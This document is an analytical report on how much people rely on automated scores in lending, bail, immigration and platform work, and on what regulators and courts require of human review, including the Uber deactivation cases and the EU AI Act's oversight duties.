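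Experience matters too, though it doesn't always make people follow the score less. Portela and colleagues asked people to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison, first alone and then with help from a version of RisCanvi. All groups moved their predictions towards the algorithm's and became somewhat more accurate. Students and professionals in data science, criminology and social work did better than online workers. In discussions afterwards, people who use RisCanvi at work said they valued it for training and for double-checking hard cases, but could not imagine leaving the decision to it. These comments don't fit well with the 95% agreement in their prisons, unless most of their cases are easy.

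Studies of automation bias generally find that people rely on a machine more when they are short of time or the task is complicated. That would help explain why the British visa officers, who had five minutes for a green application, relied on their tool. But the judges in the mid-Atlantic city were also in a hurry, and they rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain. Hurried people need some shortcut, but it doesn't have to be the score. Those judges could easily have used the charges and the defendant's address, which were on the same report.

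How closely people follow a score probably depends more on what happens to them if they follow or override it than on how much time they have. A judge may face an attack advertisement for releasing someone who then commits a murder, but seldom hears again about a harmless person they jailed. Advice to release offers protection from that blame. Virginia gave judges a score that could only authorise longer sentences for sex offenders, yet their sentences fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that one reason may be that low scores made leniency safer for judges.

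The same fear can make judges follow harsh advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual practice. Missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed, so following the advice more often did not make anyone noticeably safer. Laboratory studies, by contrast, have found that people who must account for their decisions show less automation bias. The effect may depend on what they have to account for. Having to explain their reasoning gives people a motive to check the evidence, whereas the prospect of blame for a bad outcome gives them a motive to follow a recommendation they can later use to defend themselves.

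Organisations also influence how closely people follow scores. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) stress that automation bias has individual, motivational and organisational causes as well as design-related ones. A developer can improve the screen that shows Ana's score, but the bank decides whether her loan officer needs a manager's signature to disagree with it. Requiring a signature makes disagreement harder but does not always prevent it. Hotline workers in Allegheny County did not pursue a third of the "mandatory" cases.

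The way a system presents its result also changes how people use it. Virginia's judges saw a ticked box on the cover sheet and had to turn the pages to find the score, and Kentucky's judges changed their decisions when the state added advice to a prediction they already had. Earlier research that Portela and colleagues review found that people predict more accurately from numbers than from labels such as "high risk". The number's format also mattered in one study, where people thought the risk of violence was greater when they read it as a frequency, such as 20 in 100, than when they read it as a percentage.

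Explanations don't reliably prevent people from relying too much on a model's advice. Sargeant and colleagues cite several studies in which people accepted advice more readily when it came with an explanation, whether or not the advice was correct. This is a particular concern with language models, which can produce a persuasive reason for almost any conclusion. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model of the time on the Dane County cases and found that it would have made worse decisions than the judge. But they tested it as a replacement for the judge, so their result doesn't show whether its advice would have persuaded the judge. Today's models are also far more capable.

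Finally, people bring their own opinions to a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Maryland in which staff had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly too low and discount those that were mistakenly too high. A single average of how closely judges followed the recommendations would have misdescribed how they treated both kinds of error.

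Two loan officers could do the same with Ana's score of 61. One already has doubts about her missed payments, sees the score and stops reading. The other is impressed by her payslips and attributes the score to an old hospital stay that isn't in the model's data. The bank's records would make it look as if the first officer followed the score and the second overrode it, though both may have made up their minds before they saw it.

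## What must human review include to lower the risk?

A bank can't observe what its loan officers think, but it decides when they see Ana's score, what else is in her file, how many files they get each day and what happens to them if they disagree with the score. European regulators look at these arrangements to distinguish meaningful human involvement from token review. Their criteria overlap heavily and are unsurprising, but proving that a review met them is harder, as Uber found in an Amsterdam court case.

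### Before the refusal or after it

A bank can have an officer study Ana's application before refusing her, or it can let software refuse her and then let her complain to an officer. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), distinguishes these arrangements. If a person intervenes meaningfully beforehand, the decision isn't based "solely" on automated processing, so the prohibition in Article 22 doesn't apply. Intervention afterwards is a safeguard under Article 22 that the bank must offer Ana when it relies on the contract or consent exception.

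A later review therefore can't turn an automated refusal into a human one. If no exception applies, the refusal was already unlawful when the software sent it, however thorough the later review is. If an officer properly studied Ana's file before the refusal, Article 22 gives her no right to a second review, though the Consumer Credit Directive now does.

The two arrangements also help different numbers of people. If software marks 80 reliable borrowers for refusal and officers correct half of the errors before the decisions go out, 40 people are wrongly refused a loan. If officers review only on request, perhaps 20 of the 80 ask and 15 of them succeed, which leaves 65 without a loan. Officers correct a larger share of the files they review in the second case, because applicants tell them what the file left out, but most of the 80 never ask. Some people don't know they can ask. PPC Land's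 *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

Sometimes human review comes too late to be of any use. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a checklist from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of flights, where a decision can take effect before anyone has had time to intervene. If software wrongly stops a traveller from boarding, the mistake may not be corrected until after the plane has left.

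### What regulators look for

The EU guidelines of 2017 warn organisations against "fabricating human involvement". They say the reviewer must have authority and competence, and must consider all the relevant data. The Spanish checklist is more detailed and adds independence, resources and time.

A reviewer's authority is the easiest element to check on paper. AEPD describes a prison officer who handles a parole request that includes an algorithm's prediction of reoffending. The officer can change neither the prediction nor the judge's decision, so their involvement doesn't count as review. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of the British exam regulator Ofqual. In 2020 Ofqual's algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power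 to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

Competence means knowing both the subject and the system. The officer who handles Ana's application should understand consumer lending and know that the score has no input for a stay in hospital. Expertise in the subject alone isn't enough. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among experienced readers as well as beginners.

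A reviewer also needs information that the score doesn't already contain. The Dutch draft gives several examples of what a person might notice:

- A misplaced comma has turned an ordinary amount into an apparent sign of fraud.
- An address field is empty because the person's address is protected.
- A warehouse worker whom the algorithm flagged for clocking in late had a dentist's appointment.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks a decision may still count as solely automated if assessors have no room to judge whether they need facts beyond the score. Access to those facts is probably the most important element of human review in lending. An officer who sees only a score of 61 has no basis for disagreeing with it, even with full authority, excellent training and plenty of time.

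More information isn't always better, though. According to the draft, requests for it can burden people, and the GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data. To learn why Ana missed two payments, her officer needs only a letter confirming the dates of her stay, not her medical records.

Reviewers must also be able to disagree with the system without being penalised. The Spanish authority warns against limiting how many decisions they may dispute, and notes that an organisation's investment in a system can discourage questions about it. The EDPS adds that staff may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. Reviewers can also be pressured to favour a particular outcome, whatever the score. In a Dutch example, an intermediary that assesses insurance claims tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often, though they might be free to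 contradict the algorithm whenever it recommends paying.

The EU guidelines ask organisations to record in their data protection impact assessment how much humans are involved and at what stage. The assessment describes the procedure but can't show what happened to Ana. A note saying "reviewed, agree with score" adds very little, but one saying that her payslips show €200 a month less than she declared at least shows that someone opened them.

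The legal test in the United Kingdom is now whether human involvement was meaningful. The ICO's guidance on AI, written before the new law took effect, sets a similar standard. Under the guidance, reviewers should weigh up the recommendation, consider all the input data and take other factors into account. If a reviewer routinely agrees with the system and can't demonstrate a genuine assessment, their decisions may count as solely automated. An honest officer who agrees with a good model in 97% of cases therefore especially needs notes showing how they assessed each case.

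The Dutch authority says its questions are not a checklist, since some won't apply to every process. It also warns that attention to the details of review can keep an organisation from noticing that it should not be making this kind of decision at all, or should not be using an algorithm to make it.

The EDPS says organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should presume "automation by default" and treat the system as if it were operating alone. It doesn't offer this as an interpretation of the law or say how heavy the reliance has to be. But it is sensible advice for a bank, which could otherwise spend years trying to establish how each of its officers reaches decisions.

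### Ninety-six seconds a file

Time is the only element of human review that an outsider can check with simple arithmetic. The Spanish authority imagines a reviewer who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day, which means reading about 21 pages a minute.

If one loan officer receives 300 files in an eight-hour day, each file gets 96 seconds, or 78 if breaks and meetings take an hour and a half. If it takes 12 minutes to read an application, check the payslips and consider the score, the officer can properly review 40 files in eight full hours. Reviewing all 300 would take 60 hours, a full day's work for seven and a half officers.

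The average alone doesn't prove that every review was token. The officer could spend five seconds on each of 270 files and 15 minutes on each of the other 30, and finish with a few minutes to spare. Only those 30 applicants would get a real review. Article 22 applies to each decision separately, so the careful reviews can't make up for the quick ones. A bank should therefore look at how the times are distributed as well as the average.

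The bank could save time by having officers study only the files that score below the cut-off. If that is 90 of the 300, the work takes 18 hours, which three officers can manage. This resembles the Commission's advice to lenders in 1992. But the officers would know the recommendation before they opened any file, because they would receive only files with low scores. The bank could mix in some files with good scores, though this would give the officers more work.

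### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Uber's review procedure had written protocols and more staff than most banks would assign to a small loan. A group of London drivers, supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, challenged it in the Dutch courts after Uber deactivated some of their accounts for fraud.

Uber's defence, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, was that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two employees of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's findings. Both employees had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first judgment. The court in that case accepted that people had made the decisions.

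The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023, holding that the deactivation of three of the four drivers was based solely on automated processing. Uber hadn't explained how its employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that Uber's team worked in Kraków, and that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to after a temporary block and before deciding whether to make it permanent. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers, presents the ruling as a rejection of Uber's attempt to rely on "humans in the loop".

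The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, and the court found the interview enough to make real human intervention plausible.

The judgment establishes that Uber, which employed the reviewers in Kraków and wrote their protocols, couldn't show what they had done, not that they had done nothing. It seems fair to put that burden on Uber, since the drivers had no way of finding out. The interview was good evidence because it gave the reviewers information the software didn't have, but other evidence is possible. If the software had flagged a driver for a detour, a note that the usual road was closed that evening would also show that somebody had looked into the matter.

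Requiring two employees to agree offers less protection than it might seem to. Suppose each reviewer misses half of the software's false alarms. Both will miss a quarter of them if their mistakes are independent, but close to half if they read the same screen and defer to it for the same reasons.

The finding on human review also determined whether the drivers could learn how the system worked. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises the court for limiting the GDPR's right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, since an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Austria's data protection authority had granted a request for an explanation in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. Under the Dutch court's reading, a company that proves there was meaningful human review is exempt from both the duty to explain and the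 prohibition on fully automated decisions.

On the same day, the court decided a related case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists the processes that the court treated as automated decisions in the Uber and Ola cases, which include deactivation, assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating a "fraud probability score". Nobody could review every ride assignment while the passenger waits. For such decisions, a company has to rely on an exception to Article 22 and offer review afterwards, or argue that a single ride doesn't affect the driver significantly.

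In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to carry out the April ruling, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### The fine of €825 million

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, after a complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers. It handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers who were flagged for possible fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The authority also found that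 Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has since ended the violations.

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's account of the fine, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention", whereas in the Amsterdam appeal Uber pointed to reviewers whose work the judges doubted. The French decision therefore gives little guidance on how good a review has to be. It is more useful on the timing of review, because some drivers lost their income as soon as the software flagged them, before any employee was involved.

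Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber strongly disagreed with the decision, called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. It has since done so. The company said its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. It also said fraud suspensions were usually brief and never made permanent without human review. It disputes the facts on low ratings, saying it has never automated a permanent deactivation.

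If Uber is right about permanent deactivations, part of the authority's decision may be overturned, but Uber's answer on temporary ones is weaker. A review before permanent deactivation doesn't help a driver who has already lost a week's income to a false alarm, although an hour's suspension might be too short to count as a significant effect. Uber said it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, but that figure leaves out the other four years and everyone it suspended on suspicion of fraud. According to PPC Land, the authority has not published a total. PPC Land puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, below the legal maximum of 4%.

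Further cases may test the decisions that nobody could review in advance. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation claims that Uber breaches Article 22 by using software to set drivers' pay for each ride and choose which driver is offered it. Separately, the group PersonalData.io told Reuters that it was preparing a class action for compensation.

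Regulators may next question employers that use scores for hiring. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the work of the national authorities, has chosen recruitment for its 2027 joint enforcement action. Recruiters have much the same capacity problem as the loan officer with 300 files, and rejected applicants rarely learn whether anyone read their applications.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

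The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring and recruitment. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system. If a credit reference agency sells Ana's bank an AI scoring system, the agency must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The bank's staff must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. When AI identifies people from biometric data at a distance, a stricter rule requires at least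 two competent people to verify the match separately. Uber's rule about two employees didn't clearly require this.

Article 26 is for the deployer, in this case the bank. It must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor how the system performs, and tell the provider about risks
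- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, or with the records that financial services law already requires
- tell applicants that it uses the system to make decisions about them or to assist in making them

The Act's duty on automation bias is weaker than it sounds. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it falls on the provider. A warning printed next to the score doesn't reduce the officer's 300 files. They also question whether the duty should aim at awareness, and suggest that the technical standards under the Act should draw on research into how people work with AI. The European Commission's experiment with bankers and recruiters gives their doubts some support, since people followed the biased system about as often as the fair one despite a warning. But everyone who saw the biased advice also saw the warning, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have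 done without it.

A bank could meet both articles and still make decisions that fall under Article 22, because neither article requires a person to examine every application. For example, a trained employee might monitor the overall refusal rate and stop the system if something looks wrong, while the software refuses Ana's application without anyone opening her file. This oversight is useful, but the decision about Ana is still solely automated.

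Article 14 of the AI Act concerns what an officer who sees each file is able to do, while Article 22 of the GDPR depends on what happened in the individual case. An officer who clicks "refuse" after ten seconds may have had an excellent screen with a clearly marked override button. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a credit agency's score can itself be a decision if the bank draws strongly on it, even if the bank's screen is well designed. The AI Act expressly leaves the GDPR's rules in place, so compliance with one can serve as evidence under the other but can't replace it.

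### Judging before seeing the score

One way to make review more independent is to delay showing the score. The officer reads Ana's application, records a provisional decision and the main reason for it, and only then sees her score of 61. The officer records the final decision in a separate field.

Writing down reasons before seeing an automated score might keep an assessor from doubting a sound judgment because of the score. The Dutch draft gives an example. An assessor interviews a job applicant and concludes that the applicant lacks leadership qualities, but begins to doubt this after seeing that an algorithm gave the applicant a 9 for leadership, based on the writing style of the cover letter. A number looks more precise than an impression from an interview, although here the impression rests on much better evidence. An assessor who had already written down two concrete reasons could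 compare them with the 9.

People can judge a case for themselves before seeing an automated score and still make good use of the score. In an experiment by Portela and colleagues, participants made their own predictions first and still benefited from the algorithm's. The finding doesn't show whether they would have done better or worse if they had seen the algorithm's prediction first.

The benefit may also wear off as officers learn to imitate the score in their first judgements. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* found this effect and suggests a remedy. Its participants made better predictions when the system used their first answer to assess whether advice was likely to help, and advised them only when it was. A bank could more simply hide the score altogether in a random tenth of files, which would also give it the data to measure reliance.

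The procedure adds little time if the bank limits it to files the officer could plausibly decide either way. At two extra minutes each, 45 such files add an hour and a half.

### Planting known errors

A bank can also test its reviewers with files whose scores it knows are wrong. For example, it might invent an applicant whose bank statements show on-time payments, but calculate the score using another person's missed payments. An officer who reads the statements should notice the error. The bank must not run this test on real applicants, because they could lose a loan as a result.

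The mammogram experiment shows why such tests are worthwhile, since nobody could have predicted from the radiologists' qualifications how much the wrong suggestions would affect them. The faulty scores in Allegheny County served as an accidental test, which showed that child welfare workers tended to miss errors that made scores too high. A bank that found the same pattern would know that its officers were better at protecting the bank from bad loans than at protecting applicants from wrongful refusals.

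A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors an officer catches. If an officer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 60%, but the officer's true rate could easily be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The bank would learn more by combining the results of all its officers than by ranking them. The test also works only if officers can't recognise the planted files, and it covers only errors that are visible in the file. It can't show whether an officer would have rung Ana to ask about the missed payments.

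### Sampling finished decisions

In sampling, a second person re-examines randomly selected decisions, preferably without seeing the score or the first officer's conclusion. AEPD recommends reviewing the process continuously, and having more than one supervisor in some cases, because even the people who check the reviewers may defer to the machine.

Suppose a bank refuses 2,000 people a month, 40 of them wrongly, and a senior officer re-examines 100 refusals. On average, the sample will contain two of the 40. There is a 13% chance that it contains none, so one month without errors in the sample proves little. If it contains two and the officer spots both, 38 people remain wrongly refused. Sampling can reveal that the review isn't working, but it can't replace a review for the applicants who weren't in the sample, and it doesn't take their refusals outside Article 22.

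Sampling reviewers' work produces the kind of evidence that the Amsterdam judges looked for and did not find. If Uber had sampled its risk team's work, it could have reported how many alerts the reviewers rejected, what additional facts they used and how often they spoke to the driver. Those figures might have helped Uber's case, or the company might have learned from them years earlier that its procedure was largely symbolic.

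The sample of audited decisions should include overrides of the score as well as agreements with it, because overrides can make decisions worse, as they did for most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied. If a bank's auditors treat only agreement as suspicious, its officers can satisfy them by occasionally overriding the score for no good reason.

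## When does reliance mislead as a measure of risk?

A bank officer who overrides automated scores for no good reason reduces the bank's reliance on them without making any applicant safer, so low reliance doesn't always mean low risk. High reliance can also be less dangerous than it looks if the score is better than the people who would otherwise decide. The measure can also mislead when a company adds a token reviewer, when many institutions share one score, or when a score affects something other than the final yes or no.

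### When following the score does less harm

The best-known argument for relying more on scores comes from a study of bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm on past cases and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to detain. With the same number of people detained, missed court dates would have fallen by 24.7%, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's policy digest on the paper. Alternatively, the courts could have detained 42% fewer people without any increase in missed dates.

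The judges had trouble with the riskiest defendants. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the judges released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. They put too much weight on the current charge, so they released risky defendants with minor charges and kept low-risk defendants with serious charges in jail. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges. This suggests that inconsistency was a large part of the problem, since the model could copy the judges' general habits but not their lapses.

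Later research has narrowed the claim. The simulation assumed that judges cared only about the risks the law told them to consider. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 reanalysis in which Rambachan used the same data but made weaker assumptions about the judges' aims. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes, and found that an algorithm would make better decisions in the cases where they made them. Whether it should replace every judge's decision depends on how bad one thinks it is to detain a harmless person.

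The algorithm in the simulation was also more complex than the tools most courts use. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, adds up points for nine factors. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that in Dane County, that tool's recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 studies of tools in actual use, which found small reductions in jailing and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The 24.7% figure shows what complete reliance on one good algorithm might achieve, not what happens when a court gives its judges a score.

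Sargeant and colleagues extend the criticism of overrides to lenders, writing that most overrides are no better than random or favour groups that are already advantaged. But the study they cite, by Angelova and colleagues, covered bail judges. Loan officers may well make the same mistakes, but nobody has shown that they do.

The objection defeats the view that reliance is harmful in itself. People who override a score can add errors and bias, as when Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants. But someone still has to establish that the score is accurate, and heavy reliance makes this harder. Like Angelova and colleagues, Kleinberg and colleagues needed the lenient judges' results to estimate how detained people would have behaved if released. If every judge had followed one algorithm with one cut-off, nobody above it would have been released, and researchers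 could not have checked the algorithm's predictions about them. A bank that refuses every applicant who scores below 65 has the same problem. It could lend to a small random sample of them to find out how many repay, but it would lose money on some of the loans.

### The token reviewer

A law that applies only to "solely" automated decisions gives companies a reason to add a person, even one who clicks "refuse" after ten seconds. At that speed, 300 refusals take 50 minutes, while proper review would take 60 hours. Adding such a clerk can exempt a company from the law if the test is whether a person took part, but not if the test is whether a different score would have changed the outcome.

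Ben Green's criticism also covers reviewers who try to do the job well. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and other official documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" involvement. Green argues that none of these approaches gives reliable protection, because people are bad at recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. It is also odd for an agency to buy an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

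According to Green, oversight rules can do harm by making a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt. Austria's employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support jobseekers should get. The service praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review.

Such rules also shift blame down to staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the companies behind the software blamed its users. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A facial match isn't a prediction of behaviour, but a bank could similarly blame a loan officer after giving them 96 seconds to review each file.

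Green does not want governments to let algorithms decide alone. Green proposes that an agency first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The agency would then publish this justification and wait for public review and approval before using the tool. If officials trust an algorithm so little that they want staff to override it often, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

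This is right about tools that are bad overall, but less convincing about a good tool that lacks one important fact about one person. Green would add the missing factor to the algorithm where possible, but no lender can build a field for every reason a customer might miss two payments. A reviewer can ring Ana and hear about the hospital. Green also accepts that workers in Allegheny County caught many of their tool's errors, and that asking people for a judgement before showing them the score can help.

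Rules on human involvement also give people something to enforce. The London drivers won partly because Uber could not show what its reviewers had done. Without such a rule, the drivers would have had to find fault with fraud software they couldn't inspect.

Courts can require human review without accepting it as an excuse for a poor tool. Palmiotto describes several EU Court of Justice rulings on the automated analysis of airline passengers' and phone users' data to find possible suspects. The Court required a person to re-examine each match before the authorities took any measure against someone, and in the case on the EU's passenger data directive it said the authorities must have enough staff and resources for this. It also required the matching criteria to be reliable, specific and non-discriminatory. That answers much of Green's objection, provided that someone tests whether the criteria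 are reliable.

### One score at every bank

When lenders in a town all use the same score, they may together shut some people out of credit, even if each lender relies on the score only lightly. Researchers call this shared use of one algorithm algorithmic monoculture. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) studies one possible result, outcome homogenisation, in which the same people get bad results from every decision-maker.

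Suppose 10,000 people who would all repay apply to the same five lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 2,000 of them. If the lenders make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five refuse any given person is 0.2 to the power of five, or about three in 10,000. Now suppose they all refuse the same 400 people because of the same faulty score, and make their other 1,600 mistakes independently.

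| How the lenders decide | Wrongly refused by each lender | Refused by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2,000 | 3 |
| Same score for 400 refusals, otherwise independently | 2,000 | 401 |
| Same score for every refusal | 2,000 | 2,000 |

In the middle row, the score decides at most 4% of the applications at any one lender. Each lender could truthfully describe its reliance as light, yet 401 people can't borrow from any of them.

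In tests on standard datasets, Bommasani found that systems trained on the same data produced more homogeneous results, and that the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. A regulator who compares only refusal rates for men and women could therefore miss the effect. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), more than 60 of the 100 largest US companies use the same service to screen CVs. The paper also cites Creel and Hellman's argument that shutting the same people out everywhere is unfair to them even if the algorithm is accurate overall.

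The best reply, from Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), is that a shared algorithm can't increase the number of people without a job if the number of jobs is fixed. Suppose three candidates apply to two firms that each hire one person. If both firms use the same random ranking, a given candidate comes last in two of the six possible orders and gets no job. If they use separate random rankings, the same candidate gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, so the chance is one in three either way.

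Lending is different, because a bank can usually approve one more applicant without refusing another. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm excludes more people if every firm takes anyone above a fixed score, but point out that this comparison assumes more places are available when firms use different algorithms. In the table, the lenders make 40,000 offers in every row. When they share a score, more of those offers go to people who already have an offer and need only one loan. A lender that runs short of customers might then lower its cut-off, which would give some of the 401 an offer.

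The example also exaggerates the benefit of separate judgements. Lenders look at the same payslips and often share the same prejudices, so their mistakes would overlap even without a common score. A common score is also easier to correct. If Ana gets the agency to delete a false record of a missed payment, all five lenders will see the new score, although until then all five could refuse her a loan because of that record.

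Shared scores may also reduce the quality of decisions. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that firms can do worse collectively with a shared algorithm even if it is more accurate than each firm's own. A shared judgement loses some of the information that separate judgements contain between them. Hedden and Raghavan think the loss is usually modest when firms can choose their own methods, because a firm profits from finding good candidates whom its rivals overlook.

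One danger is that everyone stops experimenting. In one set of simulations, people repeatedly chose whichever of two options had the better record. They were more likely to miss the better option when they all shared the same information, because an early run of bad luck put everyone off it at once. Similarly, a borrower whom every lender refuses can't build the repayment record that could prove her score wrong.

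The monoculture objection is therefore a reason to measure reliance across a whole market as well as at each lender. A regulator could ask how many people would have received at least one offer if their score had been different, which no single lender could work out from its own files. In the middle row, the answer is nearly all of the 400 people with the faulty score.

### Attention, delay and price

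A score can also harm people whose applications are approved. Suppose a bank will lend Ana €8,000 over four years whatever her score, but charges 11% interest if her score is 61 and 6% if it is 75. With equal monthly payments, the lower score costs her about €900 more in interest. A test that measures only whether she got the loan would show no reliance on the score.

Delay and scrutiny can be worse than a higher price. Palmiotto describes a tool that the UK Home Office has used since 2019 to find sham marriages. It sorts couples who want to marry into red and green categories. An investigation can delay a wedding by up to 70 days. Officials have interrupted ceremonies to ask about couples' sex lives and raided homes to see whether they shared a bed. A red rating can put a couple through this even if they are eventually allowed to marry.

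Reliance can cover these effects if "outcome" includes the price, the wait and the investigation. Yes-or-no legal tests have more difficulty with them. An official decides whether to investigate the couple, so Palmiotto concludes that the red rating isn't a decision under Article 22. Palmiotto therefore proposes a taxonomy based on what the software contributes. Its examples come from immigration and asylum:

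| Category | What the software does | Example | Main rights at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decision | Decides without meaningful human involvement | Automatic approval of citizenship applications in Norway | Reasons and a hearing |
| Automated triage | Sorts cases and assigns them to staff | Allocation of EU citizens' applications to stay in the UK after Brexit | Non-discrimination |
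| Automated suspicion | Flags people for investigation | The sham marriage tool | Private life and non-discrimination |
| Automated evidence | Helps to prove a fact | German software that estimates an asylum seeker's dialect | Access to the evidence and a chance to challenge it |

The advantage of this scheme is that older rules already apply to each category. If officials need reasonable grounds to suspect someone, they still need them when software raises the suspicion. If a person has the right to see and answer the evidence against her, that right covers a dialect estimate used as evidence. But the categories can overlap. The marriage rating starts as suspicion, and a caseworker can later use it as evidence when one partner applies for permanent residence. The scheme also doesn't rank cases by seriousness, so a two-day delay and a 70-day delay would fall under the same heading.

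*Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, 2022) sets out 12 principles for the European Law Institute, an independent organisation that recommends legal reforms. The paper separates outputs that people use in a later decision, such as rankings, from decisions about a person, which need closer control. Credit scores can fall into both categories, because a bank uses the score to make its decision, but the paper also lists scoring a person as a decision.

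The paper's other distinctions are more useful. Human oversight should be proportionate to the risk, so a firm that recruits by algorithm should check the algorithm regularly, while a school that uses one to allocate classrooms needs only occasional checks. Human review should be available for decisions selected for their legal effects, their seriousness or how hard they are to reverse. If a decision could cause irreversible damage, the person affected should be able to challenge it before it takes effect. The paper gives the example of a platform that closes an artist's account and deletes all the work in it before the artist can complain.

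The drawback of grading is that the organisation that wants to use the score often assigns the grade. The paper leaves operators much of the choice about oversight, and Canadian departments grade their own systems. A yes-or-no test gives Ana a clearer answer about whether she has a right at all. The two approaches can be combined. A yes-or-no test with a low threshold can trigger notices and explanations, while the amount of human review and the right to stop a decision in advance can depend on how much damage a mistake would do.

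### A phone contract and a deportation

Two invented organisations each score 10,000 people. One is a phone company that lets software accept or refuse customers on a credit score alone. The score is accurate, but it leads the software to wrongly refuse 100 reliable customers. Anyone refused can ring an employee who has the authority to change the result that day. Sixty of the 100 ring, and 55 get their contract.

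An immigration authority uses software to judge from voice recordings whether students sent someone else to sit their English test. The software wrongly flags 500 students. Officers treat the result as one piece of evidence and clear 400 of them, but cancel the visas of the other 100, whom they would otherwise have left alone. The authority deports them before anyone hears an appeal, and only five manage to return.

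| | Phone company | Immigration authority |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly marked by the software | 100 | 500 |
| Share whose outcome followed the software | 100% | 20% |
| Wrong outcomes | 100 | 100 |
| Put right afterwards | 55 | 5 |
| Still wrong | 45 | 95 |
| What those people lose | A monthly phone contract | Their course and their home in the country |

The phone company poses less risk than the immigration authority, even though it looks five times as dangerous when measured by reliance alone. Its better score and quick appeal leave fewer than half as many people with a wrong result, and those people can still buy a prepaid card. If the immigration authority waited for appeals before deporting anyone, many of the 100 students might never have to leave, but its officers' reliance on the software would stay at 20%.

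The second case resembles a real one that Palmiotto recounts, in which the Home Office accused tens of thousands of students of cheating in an English test because of an automated voice recognition system. It cancelled visas, and detained and deported some of the students. Audits and experts later found that the system was full of errors. Palmiotto classes the system's results as evidence, so a rule on solely automated decisions would not apply if officials had meaningfully considered each case.

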